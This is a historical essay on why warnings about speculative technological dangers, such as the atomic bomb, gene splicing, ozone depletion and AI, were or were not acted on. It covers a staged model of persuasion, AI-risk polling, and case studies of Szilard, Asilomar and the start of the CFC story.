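# Why warnings about unlikely-sounding technological dangers go unheeded, from the atomic bomb to AI

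## What a warning must do before anyone acts

People have often warned about a technology before it had hurt anyone, and sometimes before it existed. In the 1930s a few physicists worried about an atomic bomb. In the 1970s biologists worried about splicing genes, and chemists about gases that might thin the ozone layer. Others have warned about microscopic machines, AI and asteroids (a natural danger, but warnings about it met a similar reception). Many of these ideas sounded absurd at first, and the people who tried to get others to take them seriously were often laughed at or ignored. Some of the warnings eventually led to a treaty or a large government programme, while others led to no action for decades.

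Several things have to happen between a warning and a response, and believing the warning is only one of them. Disbelief is the usual explanation for the failures, and it may be right in some cases.

### Risks without an accident record

A speculative technology risk is a possible harm from a technology that does not yet exist or has not yet caused that harm, so the case for taking it seriously rests more on argument than on past events. For example, Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes self-copying robots the size of bacteria that feed on dirt or other organic matter and could eat up the biosphere if somebody released them. Nobody has built one, so there are no accidents to study, and anyone who worries about them has to reason from physics and guesses about future engineering.

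An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. One of Bostrom's examples is a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. One of its makers asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Speculative technology risks and existential risks only partly overlap. Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called only those that are both global and terminal "existential". He classed thinning of the ozone layer as global but endurable, so the ozone warning of the 1970s concerned a speculative technology risk that was not existential on his scheme. A large enough asteroid would be an existential risk with no technology involved. The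 boundaries of the concept of existential risk remain somewhat unclear. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, pointed out that one can define such a catastrophe by how things finally turn out or by humanity's prospects at the time, and that any definition using probabilities must specify which kind.

Bostrom argued that familiar risks, such as car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters like Chernobyl, have happened often enough for trial and error to shape how societies handle them. Anyone who doubts that cars are dangerous can look up the number of dead. An existential risk, however, "has never happened in all of human history", as Bostrom told the journal Global Policy, and if one did happen there might be nobody left to learn from it.

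Without a record of past cases, someone has to judge the probability. Bostrom accepted this, and held that a risk exists whenever the best-informed people at the time cannot rule the harm out, even if it later turns out to have been impossible. He therefore counted the first atomic explosion as an existential risk, because some people feared it might ignite the atmosphere, though physicists now know it could not have. This seems a sensible rule for making decisions, but it has the awkward consequence that an advocate can be right to warn of a harm that was never possible.

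The rule also lets in some odd candidates. Bostrom's list of ways the world might end goes directly from nuclear war to the shutdown of a computer simulation that we may be living in. He conceded that some readers might find this frivolous, but said such judgements should rest on reasons rather than untutored intuition. A reader who sees both dangers on one list may well trust the whole list less.

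### Four stages and how to measure them

A warning changes nothing until people notice it, believe it, rank it as urgent and act on it. The political scientist Christoph Meyer, who studies warnings of war, distinguished nearly the same steps after the first months of COVID-19. He observed in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) that many experts are content if officials hear and understand them, and do not press them to accept the advice, give it priority and act on it.

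Other researchers have divided the process into more steps. In 2000, Dennis Mileti and Lori Peek wrote that people near nuclear power stations hear, perceive, understand, believe and personalise a warning, according to the Campaign Strategy Newsletter's *Climate Change, Warnings And The Car Alarm Problem* (2009). "Personalise" is a useful addition because a man can believe that a reactor is leaking and still not think that it concerns his own street. In the four-stage version, he would complete the believing stage but not reach the ranking stage.

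The stages matter because they need different evidence. News coverage is the most convenient measure of noticing, though it records what editors published, not what anyone read. Coverage may also affect ranking. Kiousis and McCombs (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Effects and Attitude Strength*, found that politicians who got more media attention during the 1996 US presidential election also had higher public salience, which is how high something ranks among the things a person worries about or votes on. That correlation covered only eleven politicians, so it is weak evidence about dangers to humanity, and the politicians' salience could also have drawn some of the coverage.

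The ideal measure of whether people believe a warning is the probability they give it. Pollsters usually ask for something looser, and their wording can change the results a lot. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 US adults YouGov surveyed in October 2025 thought it "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would wipe out humanity. The Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), got a higher figure in September 2026 when it asked about concern rather than likelihood. It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, but someone who puts the chance at 2% could honestly say they were concerned. A national figure can also hide different trends among groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that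 the share who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

The standard way to measure how people rank problems is an open question that Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In one 2026 poll, only 1% gave an answer in the category "advancement of computers/technology", the closest to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, while 17% named the cost of living and 26% named the government.

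The contrast between 73% and 1% somewhat overstates the gap. Gallup asks about "this country" and "today", which steers people away from naming a danger that is worldwide and mostly in the future. And someone who would rank AI fourth among their worries probably doesn't show up in the table. Even so, these numbers make it hard to believe that the public ranks AI near the top.

Action on a warning shows up in who wins elections, what donors and legislatures fund, and what governments require. Supporting a policy in a survey is an earlier stage. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but respondents gave up nothing by saying so.

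A warning can also persuade its audience only in part. In *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) argued that researchers should not judge a warning's impact only by whether effective prevention followed. They noted that warnings combine claims about what will happen, why it matters to the listener and what to do about it. An audience can accept the first claim and dismiss the others.

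### An example with invented figures

Some arithmetic shows why the stage at which people drop out matters so much. All the figures here are invented. Suppose that 80% of the public hear a warning, 60% of those believe it, 10% of the believers rank it high, and 20% of those who rank it high do anything about it. The share of the public that acts is

0.80 × 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0096,

or about 1%. In a town of 1,000 people, 800 hear the warning, 480 believe it, 48 rank it high and about 10 act.

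Now suppose a campaign raises belief from 60% to 90% of those who hear the warning, and nothing else changes. The share that acts rises to 1.44%, or about five more people in the town. Even if everyone who heard the warning believed it, the share would only reach 1.6%. The table compares this with changes at the other stages.

| What changes, with the other stages as before | Share of the public that acts |
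| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.96% |
| Everyone hears the warning | 1.2% |
| Belief rises from 60% to 90% | 1.44% |
| Everyone who hears it believes it | 1.6% |
| Ranking rises from 10% to 30% | 2.88% |
| Everyone who ranks it high acts | 4.8% |
| Everyone who believes it ranks it high | 9.6% |

Doubling the pass rate at any stage doubles the result, but some stages have more room to improve. Belief, at 60%, can grow by a factor of at most 1.67 before it reaches 100%, whereas ranking, at 10%, can grow tenfold. If the invented figures had put belief at 5%, it would have been the stage to work on. That may well have been the case for some of the early warnings, when almost nobody outside a small circle took them seriously.

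The social psychologist William McGuire extended the same idea to twelve steps, from exposure to a message, through remembering it, to making it part of one's habits. Each step depends on success at all the earlier ones, and The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* compares a campaign to a chain that cannot be stronger than its weakest link. That comparison understates the losses, because they multiply. The weakest stage in the example lets 10% through, yet only 1% act. With twelve steps and a 90% pass rate at each, just 28% of the audience would reach the end.

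The model is crude in at least two ways. First, it treats the stages as independent, and they probably aren't. People who come to believe late may be less concerned. If only 5% of the new believers in the campaign example ranked the danger high, the total would be 1.2% instead of 1.44%. Widespread belief might instead make the danger seem more urgent. If the campaign also doubled the share of believers who ranked the danger high, to 20%, the total would be 2.88%. Second, the model assumes a fixed order, but people sometimes act first, because a friend did or the law required it, and form their convictions afterwards.

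A figure of 1% isn't necessarily a failure, either. One per cent of American adults is more than two and a half million people. A petition signed by all of them may achieve little, but far fewer people could be enough if they work on the problem full time or sit on the right committee.

### Warnings that bypass the public

A warning can also go from experts to officials without going through the public first. Meyer and colleagues distinguish "outside-in" warnings, which come from campaign groups and news media, from "inside-up" warnings, which intelligence analysts and diplomats pass to their superiors. Outside scientists can sometimes reach officials directly too. In early 2020, a team at Imperial College London gave the British government a model of the COVID-19 epidemic. Meyer thought it was influential partly because of its method and partly because it showed how death rates might develop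 under each policy being considered, so ministers could compare their options.

Officials go through the same four stages but face different obstacles. Most experts seldom see a warning, whereas officials receive them constantly, usually with a request for money, so they learn to ask who benefits from a claim. Meyer cited reporting that American officials discounted some early coronavirus warnings because they suspected political bias about China. He found that the most effective warners tend to know the decision-maker personally already, have a good track record, share a similar political outlook and be somewhat willing to risk their careers.

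Officials also reason from the last similar case. European governments had planned for influenza, and many people in Britain remembered the accusations of overreaction to the mild swine flu of 2009. Many Asian leaders were thinking of more dangerous viruses. Speculative technology risks are particularly hard to judge this way, because the only similar case may come from a film, or there may be none at all.

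The public still matters on this route, because elected officials care what voters will reward. One of the most successful conflict warnings Meyer came across stressed how an escalation would affect evangelical Christians and the government's chances of re-election. In the spring of 2026, AI did not look like an issue that would sway many voters. When pollsters asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections, 93% named inflation and the cost of living and 6% named AI or data centers (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

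### Five explanations

Why, then, have so many warnings failed or taken so long to work? Bostrom suggested in 2002 that the subject was new, speculative and too depressing for most people to want to think about. Five other explanations can be tested, at least roughly, against the history since 1933. More than one may hold in a given case.

- People reject what sounds absurd. They dismiss a claim because it seems ridiculous, before weighing the reasons for it, a habit known as the absurdity heuristic.
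- People wait for others to look alarmed. Many may worry privately but stay calm because everyone else looks calm, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.
- The evidence was thin and doubt was reasonable. Many forecasts of doom have come to nothing, and a listener who knows this base rate (how often claims of a given kind have proved true in the past) should want more than a clever argument.
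- The advocates were poor messengers or chose a poor strategy. An article from the World Economic Forum (2021) makes this complaint about the experts who foresaw a pandemic but did not specify how lethal it would be or roughly when it would come.
- Belief was never the obstacle, and interests and institutions were. If so, belief could spread a long way without changing much, and a warning could succeed while hardly anyone outside government had heard of it.

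## The atomic bomb, 1933 to 1945: a danger that physicists themselves doubted

The earliest of these warnings, about the atomic bomb, came from a physicist, and most of the people who doubted him were physicists too.

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, has no electric charge, so other nuclei don't repel it. When a neutron enters the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, such as uranium, that nucleus can split in two, which physicists call fission. Fission releases energy and usually frees two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei.

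Whether a chain reaction grows or dies out depends on how many further fissions each fission causes. If the average is *k*, one fission leads to *k* in the next step, *k*² in the one after that and *k*ⁿ after *n* steps. The reaction dies out if *k* is 0.9, but if *k* is 2 the number of fissions doubles at each step, reaching about a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty, as a physicist calculated for Web of Stories. About 80 doublings would be enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. In practice *k* is lower than the number of neutrons each fission frees, because some escape through the surface and others are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. A large lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface than a small one does, so there is a critical mass below which the reaction cannot sustain itself.

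Nobody knew most of this in 1933. Physicists had discovered the neutron only the year before, and they did not recognise fission until December 1938. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist in Britain, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from changing atoms was talking "moonshine". H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) contained the best-known description of atomic bombs, which destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany for London, had read the novel in 1932 and been impressed. But Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he took it for fiction and didn't ask himself whether such things could happen.

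### A patent for a reaction that would not work

Szilard read about Rutherford's speech in the newspaper, and it annoyed him enough to think about the problem as he walked around London. While crossing a street he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He didn't know of any such element, but he suspected beryllium, and told the physicist Patrick Blackett that somebody should get hold of a large mass of it. Blackett answered that "you will have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England". Szilard then asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to test the elements one by one. Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed.

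In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction and asked the British government to keep it secret. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936 after he told it that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. He also pressed his colleagues to agree on secrecy. In a letter that the historian Spencer Weart quotes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

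The absurdity heuristic may partly explain Blackett's reply, but the doubters also had good reasons. Weart writes that leading British physicists thought Szilard's proposed reactions unworkable, and they were right. The historian Alex Wellerstein examined the patent on his blog, Restricted Data, and found that it relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. One of its beryllium reactions would have used up energy instead of releasing it. Wellerstein thinks it was completely reasonable to dismiss the scheme before anyone knew about fission. A reader objected that Rutherford himself had suggested such clusters in 1920. That makes Szilard look less eccentric, but the reactions still wouldn't have worked.

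Szilard came close to agreeing with the doubters. After experiments ruled out indium, another candidate, he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. That same month the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter.

### Ten per cent

Once physicists knew about fission, the idea of a chain reaction came easily. Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all thought of it within about a week, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Physicists were still unsure whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain one.

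Szilard, by then also in New York, wanted the subject kept quiet in case Germany pursued it. He asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to speak to Fermi, who had recently arrived there. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that this was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

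The story comes from Szilard, who told it on tape some twenty years later, so the exact words and even the figure may be wrong. It has become a favourite of people who warn about AI. One example is *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, which supplements a book by the AI-risk advocates Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It suggests that the idea may simply have felt crazy to Fermi, and asks what physical argument he could have had. According to Weart, Fermi's argument was that a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. By one account he had already estimated the size of the hole that a kilogram of exploding uranium would make in Manhattan. He was wrong about the neutrons, but he does seem to have thought about the idea.

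Fermi and Szilard could disagree about what to do without disagreeing about the probability. Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down something that probably wouldn't happen, and to Szilard meant assuming that it would and taking precautions. In terms of the four stages, Fermi had noticed the danger and given it a probability that would alarm most people, but he didn't rank it as urgent.

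Szilard set out to test whether fission freed neutrons. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy one and rented a gram of radium for a neutron source. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn found in one afternoon that it did. Fermi's group found the same. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review*, and Fermi, outvoted by Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller, reluctantly agreed to ask the journal to hold them back.

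### Joliot publishes

The plan depended on Joliot, whose team in Paris was doing similar experiments. Szilard had written to him on 2 February that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that he might send a cable later proposing secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea. In mid-March, Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

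Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission freed, so that number could still be kept secret. At the end of March Szilard's friends cabled a specific plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who was first, but would delay printing them and share the results privately. Blackett and other British physicists agreed to help. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that the plan could work but went along with it. Joliot replied that the plan was reasonable but came too late, and on 7 April he cabled that he would publish.

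Weart found several reasons for this. Joliot believed in open science. He thought power stations were a nearer prospect than bombs, and he needed credit for the discovery to raise money for them. An American news agency had wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had already made the same finding. As far as the French could tell, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart thinks the French might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written, which is some evidence for the view that warnings fail because of who gives them.

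On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true average is about 2.5). The estimate persuaded physicists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, and both countries began official research. Joliot had declined to keep the danger secret, and his paper did more than Szilard's warnings to convince others that it was real.

Voluntary secrecy worked better in 1940, with the war under way. That spring Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could serve in a reactor. Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, sided with Szilard, and the number stayed secret. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. By the summer the physicist Gregory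 Breit had persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. The government had not ordered this. Biologists would similarly agree on limits for gene splicing at the 1975 Asilomar meeting. A difficult measurement was probably also easier to keep secret than the idea of a chain reaction, which three people had thought of in a week.

### A letter and $6,000

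Szilard and his friends also approached the government. In the spring of 1939 Fermi cautiously described the possibilities to a Navy committee, but nothing came of it. Afterwards a Navy adviser phoned a colleague to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist.

That summer Szilard visited Albert Einstein on Long Island and drafted a letter for him to send to President Roosevelt. Einstein signed it on 2 August. He called bombs of a new type "conceivable -- though much less certain" than a chain reaction for power (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He wrote that one such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over.

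The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter to Roosevelt only in October. Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, wrote on 19 October that he had convened a board to investigate. This Uranium Committee met two days later, and Szilard said he needed about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with the experiments to follow. The Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, told him that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. When Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, politely asked whether the Army's budget could then be cut, Adamson said they could have their $2,000.

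The committee eventually promised $6,000, which arrived in the spring of 1940. Szilard found it incredible that nobody in the United States had done any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between June 1939 and that spring. In June 1940 the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, dissolved an advisory group that included Szilard and Fermi. He feared a congressional investigation if the government spent a lot of money on the advice of recent immigrants and the reaction then failed. In August, according to The New York Review of Books, an Army intelligence officer advised against employing either man on secret work, describing Fermi as a Fascist and Szilard as pro-German. Columbia got a contract for $40,000 that November.

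Some of this was foolish, but the officials had reason to doubt. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the project, concluded that the experiments of spring 1940 had not settled whether a chain reaction was possible. Even a working reactor would not have shown that anyone could build a bomb small enough to use.

### The calculation that changed minds

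Until 1940 most physicists who thought about a bomb imagined tons of natural uranium. Over 99% of that is uranium-238, which is much harder to split than the rare form, uranium-235. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, found that kilograms would be enough if the uranium-235 were separated out, and that fast neutrons could drive the reaction. A bomb that relied on slow neutrons would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had split. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* urged secrecy because it was quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet realised that separating out uranium-235 would make a bomb feasible.

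The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check. The committee wrote in its July report (MAUD Committee, 1941) that it had started "with more skepticism than belief", but now thought that a bomb with about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a separation plant would cost about £5 million and make enough uranium-235 for three bombs a month, and it expected to have enough for one bomb before 1944. The committee admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, but it recommended giving the work the highest priority.

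The report reached Washington, where Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and won over influential Americans. The most important of them was Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. By late 1942 Bush was asking for $400 million to produce bombs, and the project eventually cost about $2 billion. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the effort as in the first three.

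OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a US Department of Energy history, attributes the report's influence partly to its distinguished contributors, whom Bush and Roosevelt trusted, so the messengers mattered again. But the contributors also provided a weight, a cost and a date for the bomb, which Szilard had lacked in 1934 and Einstein in 1939. Officials also feared Germany, where fission had been discovered and a large part of a leading research institute was working on uranium. That fear was evidently not enough by itself, since Einstein had raised it in 1939 and got $6,000. It seems to have moved officials once they also had a calculation that made the bomb look feasible.

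The public had no part in this decision. *The New York Times* printed an article about possible uranium explosions in April 1939, but the work then became secret. Even Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, did not learn until the spring of 1945 that the project on his campus was close to producing a bomb.

### Did Szilard reduce the risk?

Advocates sometimes cite Szilard as proof that one far-sighted person can act on a danger years ahead. Katja Grace tested this in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report*, Szilard made several important and correct predictions, but his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. His secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project somewhat, though this may not have mattered much, because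 the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The Einstein letter led to the Uranium Committee, but the committee doesn't appear to have caused the American project's later acceleration.

Wellerstein is more sceptical about the letter. In 2014 he told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that without it another part of the government would probably have started a similar committee, and that the bomb's timeline would hardly have changed. He called this speculative, and allowed that the committee may have kept some scientists from moving to other war work. He thought Szilard's most important contribution was the secrecy campaign, which got physicists thinking concretely about security and led to lasting institutions.

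If Szilard had succeeded earlier, he might have made things worse. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that he was later glad not to have started his search in Britain, because it might have led Germany to the bomb first. Wellerstein doubts that the search would have got far, since Szilard wasn't looking for fission. Still, funding research to find out whether a danger is real may bring that danger closer.

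### Believed, and overruled

When the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, Szilard shook Fermi's hand and said the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind", he recalled in an interview published by the American Institute of Physics. He had helped to build the reactor because he feared a German bomb. In the spring of 1945, with Germany close to defeat, he warned in a memorandum for Roosevelt that if the United States used the bomb on Japan, it would probably start an arms race with Russia, and within six years a sudden attack could destroy most major American cities.

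Roosevelt died on 12 April, before he could read it. President Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes asked how the government could get Congress to pay for more atomic research if it had no results to show for the $2 billion already spent. He also thought that a display of American military might would make Russia "more manageable". Szilard no longer had to argue that the bomb was powerful, since Byrnes already believed it and saw that power as a reason to use the bomb.

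In July Szilard circulated a petition against using the bomb on Japan. Some colleagues found it too strong, so he wrote a milder version, which 70 scientists signed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, received it on 25 July and held it until 1 August. It never reached Truman, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Szilard had more success once he could speak in public. That autumn the War Department tried to get a bill on the control of atomic energy through Congress with a single day of hearings. Szilard told the Chicago newspapers about it, scientists at several laboratories protested, and the bill never reached the floor of the House. He and many younger physicists told Congress that the Soviet Union could build a bomb within five years, while Bush and other senior advisers thought it might take fifteen. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

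## Gene splicing and the ozone layer, 1973 to 1987: unlikely-sounding warnings that were acted on

Szilard spent years trying to interest governments in the chain reaction. In the 1970s, one group of scientists warned about bacteria with foreign genes, and another warned that propellants used in hair spray could damage the ozone layer. The US government acted on both warnings within four years, although neither danger had yet hurt anybody.

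### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means joining DNA from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA so that its ends stick to other DNA cut the same way. A biologist can use these enzymes to insert a frog gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. If the plasmid enters a bacterium such as *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium and its descendants copy the frog gene along with it.

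In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. His colleague Robert Pollack worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. *E. coli* lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Berg hadn't planned to put the DNA into bacteria, but he couldn't be certain his staff were safe, so he stopped. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he also knew that many newcomers to the field were biochemists who treated viruses as chemical reagents and lacked a microbiologist's safety habits.

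By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* a working gene for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. The following July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria, which might spread cancer or other diseases. Berg and his colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the delay might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

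Berg recalled in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause. Time's *Doomsday* noted that scientists had not tried such self-policing since the physicists' appeal for secrecy in 1939. That appeal failed when Joliot published. Berg's appeal probably succeeded because Cohen and Boyer, who had developed the technique, were among its eleven signatories, and because it proposed an international meeting early the next year to discuss what to do.

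### Asilomar and Cambridge

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. Alexander Capron, who took part, told Michigan Public (2025) that people were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". The group concluded that the research should resume under strict rules, despite loud opposition from some well-known participants.

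The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued the rules in the summer of 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and exit showers (P4), and three levels for the bacteria themselves. The lowest allowed a standard laboratory strain that rarely settles in the human bowel. The middle level required a weakened strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The highest required checking the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. The NIH could enforce the rules by withholding grants.

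The public became involved late, and many people outside science were more worried than the scientists. Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain*, about a deadly microbe from space, had helped make the danger vivid. In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for gene splicing. GBH News' *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that he had been talking about Frankenstein all week, and that he told the hearing this was no joke but "a deadly serious matter". MIT's recording of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), shows him instructing the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room didn't know what the abbreviations meant.

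At a second hearing in July, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up a review board of Cambridge citizens. The city manager wrote to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had decided against a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because it would set the members against one another. The board questioned scientists for months and then recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH rules with a few additions. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban and unanimously adopted the board's recommendations. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that Vellucci also voted for them.

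David Clem, a councillor at the time, told GBH News that the ordinance did little more than rule out P4 work and extend the NIH rules to privately funded research. Phillip Sharp, a biologist who sat in the audience, later co-founded the drug company Biogen and put it in Cambridge partly because the city's rules for privately funded research were already settled. Jonathan King, who had testified that altered microbes might escape, still wishes the rules had been stronger but thinks they improved public health and safety.

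### Prudence or false alarm?

Within a few years, experience with altered bacteria suggested that the danger was very small, and the NIH relaxed its rules. By 2004, Berg wrote, scientists had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health. He conceded that the people who had seen no risk in 1975 now appeared to have been right. Biologists had also learned that genes move between species in nature, which made the mixing seem less strange.

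In that sense it was a false alarm. But hardly anybody had data in 1974, and Berg was right to speak up under Bostrom's rule, which counts a risk as real as long as the best-informed people can't rule it out. The pause only delayed some experiments for several months, and Berg thought it won the public's trust because the people raising the alarm had the most to lose from it. Matthew Cobb, a historian who attended the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, wrote in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that anyone who uses insulin should be grateful for genetic engineering and Asilomar.

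Others used the anniversary to criticise Asilomar. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argued that letting scientists govern themselves may have protected their autonomy for a while but eventually led to "reactive distrust". Critics had long complained that Asilomar ignored biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg answered that these lay far in the future and that a short meeting had to deal with the experiments people were about to do. He doubted the same approach would work for disputes such as the one over embryonic stem cells, where people have money at stake or disagree about morals.

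The pause still seems to have been a good decision. It is weaker evidence that people should trust warnings, though, because the feared harm did not occur.

### How one chlorine atom destroys ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used to propel hair spray and cool refrigerators. They were non-toxic, didn't burn, and reacted with almost nothing. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that the air contained about as much CFC-11, one of these gases, as manufacturers had ever made. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what would eventually happen to the gas. In 1973 he and Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, set out to calculate the answer, though neither had much experience with atmospheric chemistry.

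In *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), Rowland explained what they found. CFCs don't dissolve in rain, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift about for decades until some reach a height of roughly 25 to 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms that absorbs the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet is strong enough to split the molecules and free chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

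Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen. In the second, a loose oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone, pulls that oxygen away again. The net result is

O₃ + O → 2O₂

and the chlorine atom is free to start over. Sometimes it reacts with methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which stops the cycle, but another reaction can release it. The cycle ends for good only when the chlorine drifts back down and rain removes it. By then one atom has destroyed about 100,000 ozone molecules.

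A molecule of CFC-11 weighs 137 units and a molecule of ozone weighs 48. If each molecule in a gram of CFC-11 released one chlorine atom, and each atom destroyed 100,000 ozone molecules, the gram would destroy 100,000 × 48 / 137 grams of ozone, or about 35 kilograms. Sunlight keeps making new ozone, so the layer would thin to a new balance rather than vanish. But industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year, and because CFCs take so long to drift up to the ozone layer, the loss would keep growing for years after production stopped.

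Rowland and Molina at first assumed they had made a huge mistake. One night in the autumn of 1973, Rowland's wife asked how the work was going. He said it was going very well, and added, "It just means, I think, the end of the world."

### A ban before anyone had measured a loss

That exchange comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*, a 1988 profile of Rowland. He and Molina published their theory in *Nature* in June 1974, and at a press conference that September Rowland warned that the world could lose 10% of its ozone layer in 50 years. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated that a 5% loss would cause 8,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

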